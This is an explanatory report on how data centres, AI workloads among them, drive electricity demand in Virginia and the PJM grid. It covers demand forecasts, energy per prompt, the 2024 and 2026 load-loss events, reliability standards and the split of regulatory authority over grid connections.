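EPRI bases its scenarios on data centre projects that are under construction or being planned. The low scenario assumes that most of those under construction and 25 per cent of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030. The medium scenario includes all those under construction, 75 per cent of those in advanced planning and 10 per cent of those in early planning. The high scenario includes all those under construction or in advanced planning and 30 per cent of those in early planning. EPRI also counts cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out.

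These methods have different weaknesses. A count of projects can be too high because two developers may plan buildings for the same customer. A chip count avoids this problem because a factory ships each chip only once, but it doesn't show whether a building with enough power will be ready to receive the chips. The rough agreement between EPRI's medium scenario (13 per cent of American electricity) and Smith and colleagues' figure (11.8 per cent) is therefore somewhat reassuring.

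The IEA's forecast is much lower, although Smith and colleagues describe its method as broadly similar to theirs. In 2025 the IEA projected that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, and its world projection has barely changed since. If Smith and colleagues' figure of 649 TWh were right, the United States would use 68 per cent of the IEA's world total in 2030, up from about half in 2025. Part of the gap arises because the IEA expects shortages to hold back growth, while Smith and colleagues do not model changes in supply chains or in the grid power available. They also assume that American data centres receive all the specialised AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves, though Google rents out some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands. For both reasons, 649 TWh is more likely to be too high than too low, unless idle servers draw more power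 than the team assumes.

### AI's share

EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25 per cent of the electricity that American data centres use today. That was 29 to 48 TWh in 2024. If Virginia matched the national share, AI would have used between 5 and 9 TWh of the 35 TWh that the state's data centres used.

Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55 per cent of all data centre electricity by 2030. Including the servers' share of cooling and power losses would raise the figure to about 62 per cent, assuming the PUE of 1.136 that the researchers expect for AI facilities.

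The IEA instead tracks whole buildings designed for AI. It finds that their electricity use rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. An ordinary cloud building with a few racks of accelerators would count towards EPRI's share but not the IEA's, so a news report that mixes the two may appear to show a change in AI's share when only the definition has changed.

### Energy per prompt

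In August 2025 Google published a study estimating that the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Ritchie calculates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that ten simple questions use as much electricity as about ten seconds of microwaving.

Researchers outside these companies cannot measure the same systems, so they model them or test models that anyone can download. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) takes the modelling approach. It multiplies the power of the hardware serving a request by the time the request takes:

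energy in Wh = power in watts × (prompt tokens × seconds per prompt token + answer tokens × seconds per answer token) ÷ 3,600.

Suppose, for illustration, that one user's share of a server's power is 100 watts and each token takes 0.02 seconds to generate. If we ignore the prompt, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and uses 0.28 Wh. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning alone takes 400 seconds and uses 11 Wh, forty times as much as the answer.

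*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured the energy NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs used per token produced when running current open models at full load, with the software that companies use in production. GPUs and other accelerators use 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's electricity, so the whole building would use 1.4 to 2 times what such tests record. Even this adjusted figure leaves out the electricity used while servers wait for users.

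How a company runs a model can matter more than any of this. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) tested a small model with 8 billion parameters. Each request used 0.12 Wh when the server handled requests one at a time and stored numbers at high precision. With lower precision, better serving software and requests arriving at regular intervals, each used 0.0011 Wh, about a hundredth as much. Such differences help explain why published figures per query vary more than tenfold, as *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes.

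### How small prompts add up to a large total

Simple chatbot questions cannot account for much of the electricity that data centres use. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 0.088 TWh a year, about one five-thousandth of the world total for data centres. The IEA calculates that AI text answers would need less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search. The energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling at least tenfold each year.

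Video generation, long reasoning and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A billion requests a day at a thousand times Google's figure would use 88 TWh a year, or 18 per cent of the world's data centre electricity. The number of such requests is not public.

Google reports the median, which hides these heavy requests. If 999 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 240 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average doubles to 0.48 Wh. Data centres' total electricity use depends on the average, and it also includes training, idle servers and the ordinary cloud work that still makes up most of their use. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day can reasonably ignore the electricity, but a county can't conclude from this that a new AI campus will use little.

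### Virginia's forecasts since 2024

Virginia's electricity demand hardly changed from 2006 to 2020, because gains in efficiency offset population growth. Then data centres drove it up. In December 2024 JLARC published a forecast that it had commissioned from independent consultants, which found that demand would double within ten years if utilities could supply every customer who wanted power. Doubling in ten years requires average growth of 7.2 per cent a year. JLARC thought that building even half of the infrastructure needed to meet this demand would be difficult.

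The latest forecasts are for slower growth. Early in 2026 PJM lowered its expectations for the next few years but raised its longer-term growth rate for the whole region from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent a year, Utility Dive reports. For Dominion's territory the forecast is 5.4 per cent a year over ten years, which adds 69 per cent to demand, and 4.9 per cent a year over fifteen, which roughly doubles it. The comparison with JLARC's forecast is loose because Dominion's territory is not the whole state, but it suggests forecasters now expect demand to double several years later than JLARC did. PJM still expects the Dominion zone to have the largest increase in summer peak demand of any part of its grid between 2026 and 2030, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*.

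Actual growth has so far matched the slower path. Dominion's weather-adjusted electricity sales in Virginia rose 5.4 per cent in 2025. But a single year is weak evidence, especially since both forecasts depend on what happens when much larger campuses open.

Growth of 5.4 per cent a year is still fast. If Virginia's total electricity use grew at that rate from 2023, and everyone except data centres kept using 96 TWh a year, data centres would use about 48 per cent of the state's electricity in 2030, near the middle of EPRI's range.

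PJM's and Dominion's forecasts are not independent. Dominion sends PJM its own figures for data centre growth, as it did in January for the 2026 forecast (Blackwell, 2026). Dominion then uses PJM's forecast in its long-range plan (Dominion Energy, *Meeting Summary 4.29.26*, 2026). The two may therefore agree only because they share data. JLARC's consultants produced a separate forecast that largely matched PJM's at the time, which supports PJM's forecast better than agreement with Dominion does.

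Dominion has one advantage over national forecasters because it meters its customers' electricity use, and its data centre forecast draws on more than eleven years of metered demand. But seven of its 54 data centre customers account for 72 per cent of that demand, so a change of plan at one technology company could make the forecast inaccurate.

### Requests, contracts and metered demand

Much larger numbers appear in the news because reporters often quote how much power data centre companies have requested. *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026) reports that data centres had requested 70,000 MW from Dominion by February 2026, nearly three times the highest demand ever recorded across its whole system. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026) gives the company's latest contract figures.

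| Dominion's data centre demand | GW |
|---|---|
| Requests, February 2026 | 70 |
| In some stage of contracting, October 2026 | 54.9 |
| Under electric service agreements, October 2026 | over 12 |
| Demand at the system's peak, 2025 | 4 |
| *For comparison: record demand from all customers, January 2025* | *24.7* |

The contracting total rose from about 48.5 GW in December 2025, according to Reuters' *Dominion Energy forecasts annual profit below estimates, raises spending plan* (2026), to 54.9 GW less than a year later. That increase of more than 6 GW is larger than the total demand of Dominion's data centres at the 2025 peak. Most of the 54.9 GW has not yet reached a service agreement, the contract under which a customer takes power. Even the 12 GW under agreement is a poor guide to demand in any particular year, because a campus may take several years to fill.

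The metered 4 GW is further evidence that the Piedmont Environmental Council's figure of 5.33 GW for Loudoun County alone measures capacity rather than actual use. The comparison is inexact, because the 4 GW leaves out data centres supplied by cooperatives.

### Why forecasts miss

Some requests for power are duplicates. A developer with one project can apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get connected first. Blackwell noted in 2025 that new companies were entering Dominion's market to compete for data centre business. When two of them pursue the same tenant, each may request power for a building that only one will construct. Other requests are speculative, because when power is scarce a place in the queue is valuable even to a developer without a tenant. No public count separates duplicate and speculative requests from firm projects.

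Data centre owners also often oversize their grid connections at first and install servers gradually, according to the IEA. A utility that adds up the requested megawatts will therefore overestimate demand even if every project goes ahead.

Chip supply limits how quickly data centres can fill. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists advanced chip packaging, gas turbines, transformers and grid connections as bottlenecks. Forecasts of chip numbers are unreliable too. Recent forecasts have cut expected shipments for 2030 by as much as half, while forecasts of revenue from the chips rose substantially over the same period. Smith and colleagues conclude that companies will buy fewer accelerators but more powerful and expensive ones. Halving the electricity forecast to match the number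 of chips would therefore have been a serious mistake.

The effect of greater efficiency on electricity use is harder to predict. A more efficient model needs less energy to give the same answer, but it also makes AI cheap enough for tasks that nobody would have paid for before. Smith and colleagues expect the growth in computing to outweigh the energy savings through 2030. EPRI expects the same in the near term, but with less confidence.

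Projects can wait years for a grid connection, but such delays mostly change when demand arrives, so a forecast may be too high for 2028 and about right for 2032. PJM's latest revision lowered its demand forecast for the next few years and raised it for the long term, which is what widespread delays would produce. If funding runs out, however, the demand may never arrive. Technology companies can no longer pay for all this construction from their own funds, and the IEA warns that the pace of construction now depends on investors' mood.

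### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2024, an IEA graph showed data centres' worldwide electricity demand passing 1,000 TWh by 2026, according to techyes' *Data center ai crypto bitcoin mining electricity report iea*. If demand grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it will reach about 570 TWh. The graph appears to have included cryptocurrency mining, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. The IEA now does not expect data centres to use 950 TWh until 2030.

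EPRI's forecast of May 2024, by contrast, was too low. According to S&P Global, its low scenario had data centres using 4.6 per cent of American electricity in 2030, and its moderate scenario 5 per cent. Smith and colleagues estimate that the share had already reached 4.7 per cent in 2024. EPRI has since raised its projections by about 60 per cent, mainly because developers announced and started so many projects in the 18 months before the revision.

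Berkeley Lab forecast in December 2024 that data centres' electricity use would double or triple by 2028, and that still looks reasonable. Smith and colleagues, who work at the lab, now estimate 464 TWh for 2028, in the middle of the earlier range. Their estimate for 2024 is at the low end because companies had bought fewer GPUs than first reported. Since the lab made both forecasts with largely the same method, only actual use over the next few years can test them.

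This record doesn't support a simple correction, such as cutting every forecast by a third. For Virginia, metered demand and signed service agreements are the safest guide to the next few years, and the 70 GW of requests is the worst. Forecasts for the 2030s depend so much on how AI develops that forecasters can offer only a range.

### What Virginia has begun to count

Until 2026 no one in Virginia had the job of adding up what data centres use, so even JLARC had to rely on the utilities' forecasts. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) requires the SCC to collect information on the demand that data centres have contracted for with every utility, the water they buy from public and private suppliers, and the permits for their backup generators. The SCC must report to the legislature's budget committees by 1 October each year, starting in 2026.

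The order should show how much power data centres have contracted for across the state, including from the cooperatives, whose figures receive far less attention than Dominion's, but not how much they use. A new state tax may do more to reveal their consumption. Data centres now pay 1.1 cents on every kilowatt-hour, up to a combined $600 million a year. The SCC collects the tax monthly, and the Virginia General Assembly also requires operators that generate their own power to report their use every quarter.

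The tax would raise about $390 million a year on 35 TWh, and it reaches its $600 million cap at 54.5 TWh. If the state collects the full amount, as it is counting on, Virginia's data centres must already be using about 50% more electricity than JLARC's figure implies. The tax records could therefore provide the first state total based on actual use. The SCC's annual report will combine the figures for all companies, so it will be less useful for studying a particular site.

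## What does a large cluster of data centres do to the power grid?

A large cluster can run into three physical limits. Power plants must produce enough electricity at the busiest hour of the year, lines and substations must carry it to the buildings, and voltage and frequency must stay steady from one second to the next. In Northern Virginia, a shortage of lines and substations holds up new sites today, while generating capacity is the bigger worry for the 2030s. Stability received little attention until July 2024, when data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid in under 90 seconds. A similar event in July 2026 was more than twice as large.

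### Power plants, lines and stability

Grids store very little electricity, so a region needs enough power plants to meet demand in its busiest hour, plus a reserve for breakdowns. PJM requires utilities to secure capacity for the next three years of projected demand. In 2024 it projected that the region could be 1,663 MW short by 2029/30, according to JLARC. Such estimates change with demand forecasts. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of generation to back up its market, but that the purchase could be as small as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts.

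Most demand for electricity drops in spring and autumn, and the owners of power plants and power lines use those months for repairs. A PJM planner told a FERC conference in October that data centres draw nearly the same power all year, which makes these seasons harder to manage (PJM (2026)).

A region can have plenty of power plants and still be unable to supply a new building. Lines overheat if they carry too much current, transformers have fixed ratings, and operators must leave room for power to take another path if any one line fails. Utilities therefore cannot connect a large customer until they finish the upgrades that their studies show are needed. Transmission, rather than generation, limits new connections in Northern Virginia. In 2022 Dominion stopped connecting new data centres in Loudoun for three months because of transmission constraints, then added them only gradually. In July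 2024 it told customers that large connections anywhere in its zone would take 12 to 36 months longer than before, which helps to explain the current wait of four to seven years. A major line often takes five to seven years to build, far longer than a data centre. JLARC therefore doubted that $3.5 billion of Virginia transmission projects proposed in December 2023 would be running by June 2027, as PJM planned.

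A grid can become unstable within seconds. Generators across the eastern United States turn in step and produce current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If demand suddenly falls, the power driving the generators exceeds the power drawn from them, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, mostly near the lost demand, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large enough deviations can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

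### How much Virginia would have to build

For its 2024 study, JLARC hired consultants to model the most feasible and economical way to supply Virginia with electricity up to 2040. They modelled unconstrained demand, meaning what customers would use if utilities could supply everyone, and half that amount. They ran each case with and without the Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law that requires the state's two investor-owned utilities to sell a rising share of renewable power and phases out carbon-emitting plants by 2050.

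| Increase from 2025 to 2040 | Full demand, law set aside | Full demand, law met | Half demand, law set aside | Half demand, law met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity in Virginia (36,000 MW at the start) | 54,100 MW | 56,300 MW | 31,200 MW | 34,700 MW |
| Part due to data centres | 35,600 MW | 34,300 MW | 12,800 MW | 12,700 MW |
| Transmission between Dominion's zone and its neighbours (8,700 MW at the start) | 3,500 MW | 3,500 MW | 3,100 MW | 3,100 MW |
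| Net imports a year (38 TWh at the start) | 62 TWh | 73 TWh | 24 TWh | 24 TWh |

Meeting even half of unconstrained demand, with the law set aside, would take about one large gas plant of 1,500 MW every two years for 15 years, or seven or eight plants totalling about 11 GW. Virginia built gas plants at this rate from 2012 to 2018, but has not done so for 15 years straight. Dominion's October 2026 plan includes nearly 9 GW of gas, which is not far below this total, although Dominion does not serve the whole state.

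If utilities meet the law in the half-demand case, wind, batteries and "peakers", small gas plants that run only when other supplies fall short, become the difficult things to build. In the model, utilities need more wind power than all the offshore sites secured so far could provide. They also need several times the battery storage that Virginia had in 2024, about as much as Texas had already installed. Solar would be easier because they would add 650 to 700 MW a year, less than the 1,000 MW expected in 2024, though it needs land and many rural communities oppose it. Both demand cases depend on new nuclear technology, and no one had built a small modular reactor in the United States when JLARC reported.

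At full demand, large gas plants would have to open almost every year without the law and about every 18 months with it. The law makes little difference to the totals because it does not bind the electricity cooperatives, and the study projected that about 60 per cent of data centre growth would occur in their territories.

Subtracting the data centres' part from the totals leaves about 18,500 MW that Virginia would build anyway if the law were set aside, and 22,000 MW if it were met. Much of the construction therefore has other causes, such as replacing old plants with cheaper renewable ones. In the model, however, data centres account for all the new transmission between zones. The model also assumes that other states will build enough to export more electricity to Virginia, although data centres are multiplying in Ohio and around Chicago too. PJM's latest forecast of 69 per cent growth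 over ten years in Dominion's territory probably puts demand between the two cases.

### The loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone. An arrester normally diverts surges safely to earth, but this one left a permanent short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, later published an account of what followed, *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

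Protective equipment correctly cut off the line within 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a branch touching a wire, so automatic controls then switch the line back on in case the fault has cleared. The controls at each end of this line tried three times. The first attempts from the two ends coincided and the other four came separately, so the controls reconnected the line to the broken arrester five times. Including the original failure, there were six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut the nearby voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

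Computers and cooling equipment can fail when voltage drops that far, so the data centres' uninterruptible power supplies took over. A battery system usually returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites also had controls that counted disturbances and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third voltage drop, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Some other sites used a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and staff usually have to switch these back by hand too.

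The utility had not disconnected any of this load. According to *Data Center Event*, a set of NERC slides (Bauer, 2025), the load came from about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. Each site's controls protected its own computers, and because so many sites had similar controls, they all disconnected together.

The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage climbed to 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, devices that raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability. But the 1,500 MW loss was more than 1.5 times the output of Virginia's largest nuclear reactor, and operators had planned for losing power plants of that size but not for losing customers who used that much power. Planning studies did not predict such losses (NERC (2026)).

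### A larger event two years later

About another 1,500 MW of load disconnected in Dominion's zone in February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own generators. This raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of almost 3,800 MW. Operators reduced the output of power plants and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. NERC allows 30.

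The grid coped, but this event is more worrying than the one in 2024. It began without a long series of failed reconnections, and the first group of data centres to disconnect caused the second group to disconnect. It also removed more than a third of the roughly 10 GW of large computing load that PJM serves across its region. PJM expects up to 30 GW more of this load by 2030.

The remedy is ride-through, which means that a site stays connected during a brief disturbance that the grid's own protection clears correctly. Grid operators faced a similar problem when the electronics in wind and solar farms disconnected them during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019. Data centre owners have reason to be cautious, because a server that loses power can interrupt service for thousands of customers. But their batteries can cover a dip of a few hundredths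 of a second, so in many cases they could protect the servers without leaving the grid for hours.

### What NERC has required since

NERC first issued an alert in September 2025 that recommended better studies and procedures. Grid companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate ways to manage these loads. In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven actions for grid companies. Under the alert, planners should collect the settings of each data centre's protection equipment and study how much load a single fault could remove. Transmission owners should test new sites, install fault recorders and work with customers to improve ride-through. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions, and the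 alert placed no duties on data centres.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

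The 50 MW threshold may be too high for Northern Virginia. NERC's draft criteria in May started at 20 MW. In July 2024 the average loss at each connection was only about 25 MW (1,500 MW across 60 connections), so a 50 MW rule could miss many similar sites unless it counts a campus as one load.

This first set of standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements either. In early December 2026, no NERC standard yet obliged a data centre to stay connected through a routine fault, and PJM expects NERC to set such requirements in 2027. A PJM executive called the repeated disconnections "unsustainable" in September (PJM (2026)), and in November PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules for computing loads of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year (PJM (2026)).

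### Power swings from AI training

Large AI training runs cause a different kind of instability because their demand for power can drop suddenly. Demand at a 500 MW campus could fall and recover by at least 400 MW every few seconds, faster than large power plants can change their output. The swings can also grow if their rhythm matches one at which generators naturally oscillate against one another. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that computing loads have already caused "significant oscillations" within seconds, too quickly for operators to respond.

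*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes ways to damp the swings in power demand before they reach the grid. Software can give the chips dummy calculations during each pause, which keeps the load level but wastes electricity. Newer chips can limit how fast their power use changes and hold it above a set minimum, which also wastes some electricity. Batteries or capacitors near the racks can instead charge when the chips pause and discharge when they start again.

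Such storage needs little energy but a great deal of power. Covering a gap of 100 MW for two seconds takes

100 MW × 2 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 0.056 MWh, or 56 kWh,

about as much as an electric car's battery holds. No car battery could deliver it at 100 MW, however, so operators have to spread many storage units through the building.

These swings are probably a smaller problem than ride-through in Northern Virginia for now, because most data centres there do ordinary cloud work. That could change if developers build large training campuses further south in the state. PJM plans to work on limits to how fast a site's demand may rise or fall, but its November filing focuses on ride-through.

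### Gas turbines and batteries on site

A developer can avoid waiting for a new transmission line by generating power on site, as Vantage does with gas turbines in Sterling, in eastern Loudoun. A site that runs entirely on its own turbines needs no new line and adds nothing to PJM's peak demand, but it needs a gas supply and spare turbines. Four 25 MW turbines would supply a 100 MW site, but the owner would want at least one more to cover breakdowns and repairs. Gas turbines are also in short supply worldwide.

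Many owners would rather use the grid as backup. In that case the utility must keep lines and power plants ready in case the on-site turbines fail, so the saving is much smaller. JLARC found it unclear whether on-site generation would relieve the main grid.

Virginia allows most of the data centres' diesel generators to run only in emergencies and for maintenance tests. Owners could install cleaner diesel or gas engines, which may also run when demand peaks.

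Batteries can respond in a fraction of a second and cover a few hours of peak demand, but they have to recharge afterwards, and a long heatwave or cold spell may last longer than their charge. PJM therefore counted 100 MW of four-hour batteries as only 59 MW of fully dependable capacity for 2025/26.

### Cutting demand at peak hours

The grid has spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build it to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new load could use that capacity if it cut back when demand was highest. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that together account for about 95 per cent of US peak demand. They assumed that each region could always meet demand up to its highest past summer or winter peak. They then added a constant new load and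 calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below that level.

| Share of its yearly electricity the new load gives up | New load the regions could serve | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25 per cent is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Most cuts would be partial and so cover more hours, but the new load could keep at least half its power in most of those hours. PJM had the most room for new load of any region, with 18 GW at the 0.5 per cent level.

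These figures are an upper estimate of what flexibility can do, because the study did not model transmission, which is what limits new connections in Northern Virginia. A data centre in Ashburn that cuts its use on the hottest afternoons frees generating capacity, but it gets connected sooner only if the cut also relieves the overloaded lines nearby. The study also assumes that the power plants that met past peaks are available all year, but many are under repair in spring and autumn, when steady data centre demand already causes difficulty.

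Trials suggest that data centres can cut their power use when the grid is strained. In Phoenix in 2025, software from the company Emerald AI cut the power of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 per cent for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. It slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected urgent ones. Google has reduced its machine-learning load during three grid events in Nebraska, and in 2025 it signed agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to do the same. The Phoenix cluster drew less than a megawatt, though, so it is weak evidence about a full campus. Northern Virginia also has many more buildings running services that cannot pause, such as a bank's payment system, than buildings running AI training, which can resume from a saved copy.

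In 2024 JLARC found no data centre companies in Virginia taking part in programmes that pay customers to use less electricity at peak times. Company representatives said their customers' computing needs left them little flexibility, and keeping those customers satisfied is usually worth more than the payments. JLARC recommended making participation compulsory for large data centres. Its consultants estimated that data centres would provide 2,000 to 2,400 MW of capacity if they used batteries or generators to offset 10 per cent of their load in an emergency. That is roughly the capacity of one and a half of the large gas plants in the scenarios above.

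JLARC still concluded that flexibility, efficiency and more renewable power would together have only a marginal effect on demand. This is compatible with the Duke study, because a data centre that gives up 0.25 per cent of its electricity barely changes its yearly demand, but the region may need fewer plants for its busiest hours. Flexibility is therefore worth having for sites that have not yet been connected.

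Regulators have not settled how the grid should serve large loads such as data centres. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to consider new transmission services for flexible loads (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*). In October it rejected a plan by the grid operator PJM to cut off large loads that had not brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

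### Carbon emissions

A modern combined-cycle gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW from such a plant is responsible for about 324,000 tonnes a year. Smaller on-site turbines are usually less efficient and can emit around 40 per cent more for the same electricity.

The same figure gives a rough idea of what the half-demand scenario would mean with the clean energy law set aside. If the 11,250 MW of new gas plants ran at 60 per cent of their capacity on average, they would produce

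11,250 MW × 0.6 × 8,760 hours = 59 million MWh

and emit about 22 million tonnes a year, as much as nearly 5 million typical American cars. Data centres would not be responsible for all of it, and the net increase would be smaller wherever the new plants replaced older ones. Gas that leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

If utilities met the law, emissions would be much lower, because peakers run for only a small part of the year and the model assumes that gas plants switch to hydrogen from 2045. There are good reasons to doubt that utilities will comply on schedule. Dominion's 2023 plan kept carbon-emitting plants open past the law's 2045 closure deadline, citing growing demand as one reason. Utilities can also pay a penalty instead of meeting their renewable targets, and they recover the cost from their customers. Cooperatives can buy power from anywhere in PJM's market,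 including coal and gas plants in other states.

Delay could also raise emissions. If utilities cannot build fast enough, JLARC expects them to keep old fossil fuel plants open for longer, and a coal plant emits more than twice as much per MWh as a modern gas plant. Flexible data centres would not avoid this, since they would rely on existing plants running for more hours. The large technology companies pay for wind and solar farms, some in PJM's region, but JLARC could not establish how much of the companies' growing demand these offset.

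## Who decides whether a data centre may connect to the grid?

In Virginia, the decision is split between the utility, which handles the request; PJM, the regional grid operator, which checks the effect on the wider grid; and the State Corporation Commission, which approves the larger power lines. Each can delay a project, but none has a clear right to refuse one on the grounds that the region is short of power plants. Federal officials have been trying to write rules for large loads since October 2025, and much of the argument is about how far federal authority extends. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected PJM's plan to interrupt power to some new data centres during shortages, and PJM has since proposed a different reform.

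### From application to a live substation

A developer that wants 300 MW in Dominion's territory starts by asking Dominion for service at a particular site. Dominion's engineers study whether the nearby lines and substations could carry the load. If the developer goes ahead, it signs three agreements in turn. Dominion designs the substation and its connections under the first, a substation engineering letter of authorisation, and starts building under the second, a construction letter of authorisation. The customer takes power under the third, the electric service agreement. A developer that drops out after signing either letter must repay what Dominion has spent.

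Dominion also plans most of the new lines a data centre needs. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM and its utilities, describes the process. Each transmission owner studies requests under its own procedures, and lines that serve only local demand count as "supplemental projects". Other utilities and customers can comment on these projects in PJM's committees, but PJM checks only whether a project would harm the rest of the grid. When many new loads together strain the regional network, PJM plans the larger lines itself. It also adds the expected demand to its forecast, which affects how much generating capacity utilities must secure.

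If a data centre is served by a cooperative that relies on Dominion's high-voltage lines, the cooperative must also arrange a new delivery point, where power passes from Dominion's system to its own. It must give PJM as much notice as it reasonably can.

New lines of 138 kilovolts or more generally need a certificate from the SCC, which considers whether the line is necessary, where it should run and how it would affect the landscape and historic sites. Residents along the route can take part in the case. The SCC rules only on the line, but a data centre campus that depends on the line cannot open at full size without it. Once the lines and substation are ready, Dominion tests the equipment and switches on the supply. The developer also needs separate approval from the county to use the land.

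A new power plant goes through a much more formal process than a data centre. PJM studies plants in groups, in three phases, and after each phase the developer must decide whether to continue. FERC found that PJM's tariff, the rulebook for its prices and terms of service, has no specific study requirements for large loads such as data centres.

### The duty to serve

Virginia gives each utility a monopoly in its territory. In return, the utility must provide adequate service at reasonable rates to anyone along its lines who wants it, whether a household or a data centre.

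Utilities' duty to serve customers was easier to meet when customers were small. JLARC considered delaying service one of utilities' main ways to protect the grid if construction falls behind demand. It found that utilities appear able to delay a large customer when the lines are inadequate, as Dominion did in Loudoun in 2022. It was less clear whether they may do so when the lines are adequate but the region has too few power plants. JLARC recommended that the legislature allow utilities to delay service, but not deny it, for either reason. It is unclear whether the legislature has since done so.

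A utility that could refuse customers would in effect choose which businesses may operate in its territory. If it can only delay them, it still has to build the infrastructure to serve them. But a long enough delay amounts to a refusal for a developer, for example when a company needs its chips running within two years and the utility promises power in seven.

PJM has no clear power to refuse a connection either. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM may turn away loads it cannot serve reliably, and argued that new loads should wait in a queue for capacity. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. It found that PJM must identify capacity shortfalls but is not required to solve them, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint Establish PJM Authority Reject Large Loads*, though it said the monitor had raised "very important issues". PJM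 had not sought this power. In a letter that January, PJM (2026) told its members that its board was not acting to restrict new connections at that time.

### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales of power for resale), and leaves retail sales to the states.

Both state and federal regulators have a role in supplying power to a large data centre. The data centre usually buys its power from Dominion at retail, on terms that the SCC approves. But the power arrives over the interstate grid, and Dominion obtains the transmission service for the customer. FERC can therefore regulate the dealings between PJM and Dominion, while Virginia regulates those between Dominion and the data centre.

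In June 2026 FERC claimed exclusive authority over the transmission service that utilities take for large loads, including the studies that determine which grid upgrades are necessary. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), it left the states authority over the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the data centre. FERC declined to say who has authority over the other parts of connecting a large load. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) notes that FERC had avoided a similar question in December 2025, when it ruled on data centres built beside power plants.

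### The Energy Department's request

The Energy Department wanted FERC to go further. On 23 October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, sent FERC a draft proposal under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule but leaves the decision to FERC. According to the law firm White & Case, the department asserted that FERC already had the necessary jurisdiction. Under the proposal, which covered loads above 20 MW, connection procedures and agreements would be standard across the country, and grid operators would study large loads together with power plants.

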